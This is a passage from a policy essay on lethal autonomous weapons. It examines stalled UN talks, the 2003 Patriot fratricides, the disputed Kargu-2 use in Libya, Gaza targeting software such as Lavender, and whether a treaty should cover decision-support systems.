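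Worsening relations between states have also disrupted the CCW's meetings. In November 2024 Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the annual meeting, which continued informally and without a livestream, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). A year later the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair the meeting, and reduced it to half an hour of administrative decisions. In 2026 procedural disputes kept the review conference from examining how states were applying the convention's existing rules, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Those rules cover mines and incendiary weapons, so the image of the killer robot can't be responsible for that failure.

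But bad relations can't explain the original refusals, which came from both allies and rivals. In 2026 the United States and Russia again opposed binding rules together. RBC-Ukraine reported that the American delegation said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at a summit, but the delegation still declined to support a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty have also contributed to the delay by staying in the CCW. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt there, while those against autonomous weapons had stayed for two cycles of review conferences by 2021, partly because of the pandemic, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*. Another reason to stay is that so few countries can build these weapons well that a treaty without the main producers would be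 worth less. Sauer still argued, in *Stepping back from the brink*, that regulation was feasible. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November 2026 that states could conclude a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the landmine ban took, but that ban was negotiated outside the CCW and didn't need Russia's consent.

### Would there have been talks without it?

The image may also have helped start the talks it is said to have slowed. Nearly all governments say that the campaign put the subject on the agenda, and the phrase "killer robots" helped the campaign interest journalists in a weapon that had not yet hurt anyone.

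In 2009, though, the same image had led disarmament specialists to dismiss the idea, so the image alone wasn't enough to start talks. The campaign and the UN's rapporteur also had arguments about law and dignity that didn't depend on films. The rapporteur's report influenced the decision to hold talks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States convene to discuss killer robots*. Blinding lasers also reached the CCW without any famous film about them.

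But people already dreaded blindness, and autonomous weapons caused no injury that they feared in the same way. Without the image of the robot, the campaign would probably have found it harder to interest the public before anyone had died. Governments might then have waited for the first well-documented killings, as they had with landmines. If so, the few sessions spent on stop buttons and self-learning machines mattered much less than the years gained by starting early.

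## Does the fear fit the automation already in use?

Some researchers, including Bode and Huelss, think the image of a future robot draws attention away from what armies have already automated. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the debate is mostly about future technology and neglects air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces operate. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* adds that researchers first studied military AI mainly as part of weapons, while armies seem to be using more of it in decisions made before an attack.

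If these critics are right, the fear of automated war may be justified but directed at the wrong machines. Cases from Iraq, Libya, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran offer an incomplete test of this, because often only the armies involved know what a person actually decided.

### How software makes a target

A precise bomb can still hit the wrong house. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who helped organise academics against Google's work on Project Maven, asks how the house came to be on the target list. The process she describes starts with more drone video than analysts can watch. Software compares the frames and picks out movement. Analysts treat regular movements as normal and departures from them as suspicious, and they add phone records showing who has contacted whom. A man without a uniform can become a target because of where he goes and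 whom he calls.

In Suchman's view, the people who choose the categories for this process help to decide who counts as an enemy. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories to train Maven's first software, and she asks what distinguishes an "ISIS pickup truck" from any other. She borrows a distinction from computer scientists who criticised missile defence in the 1980s. Engineers can verify that a program follows its specification, but that does not show that the specification fits the world.

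Suchman also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Only 52 of them, 1.6 per cent, were known high-value targets. The bureau identified 190 as children and another 534 as civilians, and listed the remaining 2,565 as "other".

These figures suggest that the attackers often knew little about the people they killed, though "other" does not mean innocent. The figures don't measure the effect of automation, because people flew those drones and approved the strikes. Suchman predicts that more automation can only make such campaigns worse. She knows that armies see human mistakes, such as the American strike that killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan in 2010, as a reason to automate more, and replies that nobody can specify situations like that one in an algorithm. Her reply is convincing for software that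 has to judge what a person intends, but less so for software that only has to recognise a tank.

### A standard that nobody announced

Bode and Watts focus instead on how habit shapes what militaries accept as human control. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. As designers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, sometimes with only seconds to object. No government announced that this was enough human control, but armies bought the systems, trained crews to use them and came to regard the arrangement as normal. Bode and Watts call this an unspoken norm and fear that it will undercut any stricter standard that diplomats write in Geneva.

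The Pentagon directive now contains some of the norm, in its exemption for supervised defences. Many campaigners also treat air defence as acceptable, as Bode and Watts would expect. But Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong. When a crew correctly overrules its computer, there is no accident to investigate, so the report cannot show how often supervision fails.

One of the cases also fits their argument badly. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. The operator could not reach his superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian officials said he had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. As Bode and Watts acknowledge, airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them, which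 suggests that the crew were operating the system manually. If so, a person probably misclassified the airliner, though the short time still mattered.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have documented unusually well how Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew that mistook the British Tornado for a missile on 22 March 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado had not responded to the system's electronic query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. Its transponder had a fault that its airmen did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United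 States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The software also used a very broad description of a radar-homing missile, based on models from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

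Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. Even careful operators can show it. An operator who has watched a system give correct answers for months has good reason to believe the next one, and to reject it he needs other information and time to consider that information. The Patriot crew had little of either. Supervising a machine is also hard to do well, because an operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then far too much. The commander of the army's air defence centre asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

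His question reached John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second shootdown happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit the US Navy F-18.

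Nobody in that chain intended to fire at that moment. The officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a precaution meant to give people more control caused the firing. This incident is the strongest documented support for the fear that people will stop making the decision to kill, and it involved software much simpler than today's AI.

What happened to those involved also supports some of the worries about accountability. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew that fired at the Tornado, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. In the F-18 case, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

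Even so, the system made very few mistakes for the number of aircraft it could have hit. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, so the two wrong shots amount to about one per 20,000 flights. But the Patriots fired at only 11 objects in all, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries probably destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It recommended giving operators more control.

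The army then required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before firing. This counts against the idea that the standard of human control only declines, since commanders tightened control even though the new rule made the Patriot less useful against fast missiles. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments made without questioning the trend towards automation. Armies also have a particularly strong reason to correct a weapon that kills their own pilots, and may be slower to act when it kills other people.

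### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a robot hunted people on its own is much less certain. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described the Libyan government's 2020 campaign against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The extract in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish helicopter drone that carries explosives. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been set to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

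The panel did not say which attacks the Kargu-2 made, whether it was in autonomous or manual mode, or whether it killed anyone. Haftar's forces suffered heavy casualties, but from several kinds of weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore refers to a "possible use". The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) called the operation the first known case of robots sent to find and kill people, a firmer claim than the panel had made.

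The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. So did Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, who said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites unnamed sources who said that the drones had flown to the area by themselves but that operators on the ground had decided when to strike. All these people had reasons to deny an autonomous attack. But the manufacturer had advertised a mode in which the drone could attack without a data link, so the dispute is about how soldiers used the drone, not what it could do.

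That distinction explains why the case remains unsettled. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was capable of, but they may not be able to tell which mode its crew had selected. The Libyan case is good evidence that weapons capable of autonomous attack had reached a war by 2020, but it only weakly supports the claim that one had killed without a person's approval.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

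The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, are decision-support systems, like Maven. They are not autonomous weapons, because they do not fire anything. The Gospel uses surveillance data to propose targets, mainly buildings. Lavender, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The investigation that made the Gospel widely known quotes a former intelligence officer who called the result a "mass assassination factory". In a 2024 article for the AI Now Institute, Suchman argues that supporters of such software had promised greater precision, but that the army used it in the bombing of Gaza to produce targets faster. She notes that outsiders do not know how the army checks its data or what puts someone in a category such as "person of interest". Suchman is a critic who relied on press reports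 and had no access to the system, so her account is better evidence of what the software was for than of how well it worked.

Abraham's report on Lavender, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, that a check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that the army had used its lists anyway. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to verify each target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists, but they dispute what it did and how carefully people checked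 its results.

If the officers were right, a reviewer had 20 seconds for each name. That is enough time to read the name and listen to part of a recording, but not to find out who else uses the phone, whether the man has moved house, or why the software gave him a high score. If ten names in every hundred are wrong, and two of those belong to women, a reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will catch two mistakes and approve eight. About 92 per cent of his approvals will still be correct, so his experience will seem to give him good reason to trust the list.

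The table shows how many officers the army would have needed to review all 37,000 names in 30 eight-hour days. Only the 20-second figure comes from Abraham's report.

| Time for each name | Names one officer can review in a day | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 78 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 309 |

An army that had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists could plausibly have found 78 trained analysts, even though they are scarce in a war. The Patriot crew had one minute because they thought a missile was coming, but nothing comparable forced a reviewer in Gaza to finish in 20 seconds. If the 20-second figure is right, commanders chose that pace and could have slowed it without changing the software.

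### Ukraine, Iran and the position in 2026

Much of the autonomy in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones is terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the image and steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has chosen the particular target, usually only seconds before impact. Under the Geneva chair's explanation of the draft definition, such a drone would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. It would if the software could pick another vehicle after losing the first.

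Ukrainian units have also attacked with uncrewed ground vehicles. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Its soldiers steered the machines remotely. The attack looked more like a robot film than anything a Patriot does, but people made more of the decisions than they do when a Patriot is in automatic mode. Suchman told The Signal in 2025 that people still controlled most combat robots remotely, though she expected more robots to fight on their own soon.

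The use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran is harder to assess. Mother Jones's reporting on it does not establish how long anyone spent on a proposed target or how many proposals people rejected. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the officer who had 20 seconds to review a target was also in the loop. To judge the human role, outsiders would need records of what each reviewer saw and how often reviewers disagreed with the software. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information often does not show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

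Campaigners said that month that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases in conflict zones, but not widely, according to CNA, which did not name the speakers or the cases. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went further, telling reporters that "these weapons enable atrocities". The first, more cautious statement fits the public evidence better, because usable autonomous weapons exist but a person still picks the target in most documented drone killings.

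### What the cases show about the two fears

The record supports the fear that people will give up the decision to kill, though they have mostly done so gradually. In the F-18 case, nobody intended the launch. In the officers' account of Gaza, if it is true, people approved deaths without knowing enough to refuse. In both cases people were still involved but exercised little judgement, which Article 36 had warned about when it asked for control to be "meaningful".

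The evidence for flash war is much weaker. None of these cases shows automated systems starting or widening a war, and the escalation experiments with language models took place in simulations. The closest case is a third Patriot incident in 2003, when a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, believing he faced an enemy missile site, fired at it. A machine's action provoked a shot within moments, but a human decided to fire, and the two sides were allies who could stop.

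No weapon in these cases refused an order or pursued a purpose of its own, so the cases don't support the fear that machines will escape command. They give slightly more support to the fear that automation will help a few people rule everyone else. Software that watches a whole population and proposes whom to kill would be useful to a dictator, who would need fewer analysts. The public learned about Lavender because six officers talked to a journalist, and a government that needed fewer officers would have fewer potential witnesses. But Israel still relied on thousands of soldiers and pilots to carry out its campaign in Gaza, so software that could concentrate power had not yet made other people unnecessary.

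The critics are therefore right that the image of a robot soldier is a poor guide to present dangers, but it is less clear that the image has kept people from noticing those dangers. Suchman has written about drone video and target lists while working with the campaign against autonomous weapons, and Bode and Watts support the treaty the campaign wants.

### Whether a treaty should cover decision-support systems

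A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender and the Gospel, because people approve the attacks that follow. Someone who thinks these systems are the main problem may conclude that the treaty would not address it.

The reply is that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't address another danger. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, did not stop armies from shelling towns. Weapons that attack without anyone's approval are still uncommon, and governments may find it easier to limit them now than once their armies depend on them. Decision-support software is also much harder to define, since the term could cover anything from a target-scoring program to a digital map. Adding it to talks that work by consensus would give reluctant governments more to object to.

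Existing law also applies to the reviewer. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A 20-second check may break that rule whether the name came from software or from an informer. Governments could require longer reviews, record them and investigate failures without waiting for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

This reply has one serious weakness. If a treaty covers only weapons that can attack without approval, an army could still build one that always waits for an operator to press a button but gives her only two seconds to press it. The chair's reading would cover a weapon whose crew had switched off its automatic setting, but not one without such a setting. Bode and Watts propose that, for approval to be meaningful, the operator must understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation,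 and be able to question the system's choice. Governments could apply those conditions to decision-support systems separately, without delaying a treaty on weapons that need no approval.
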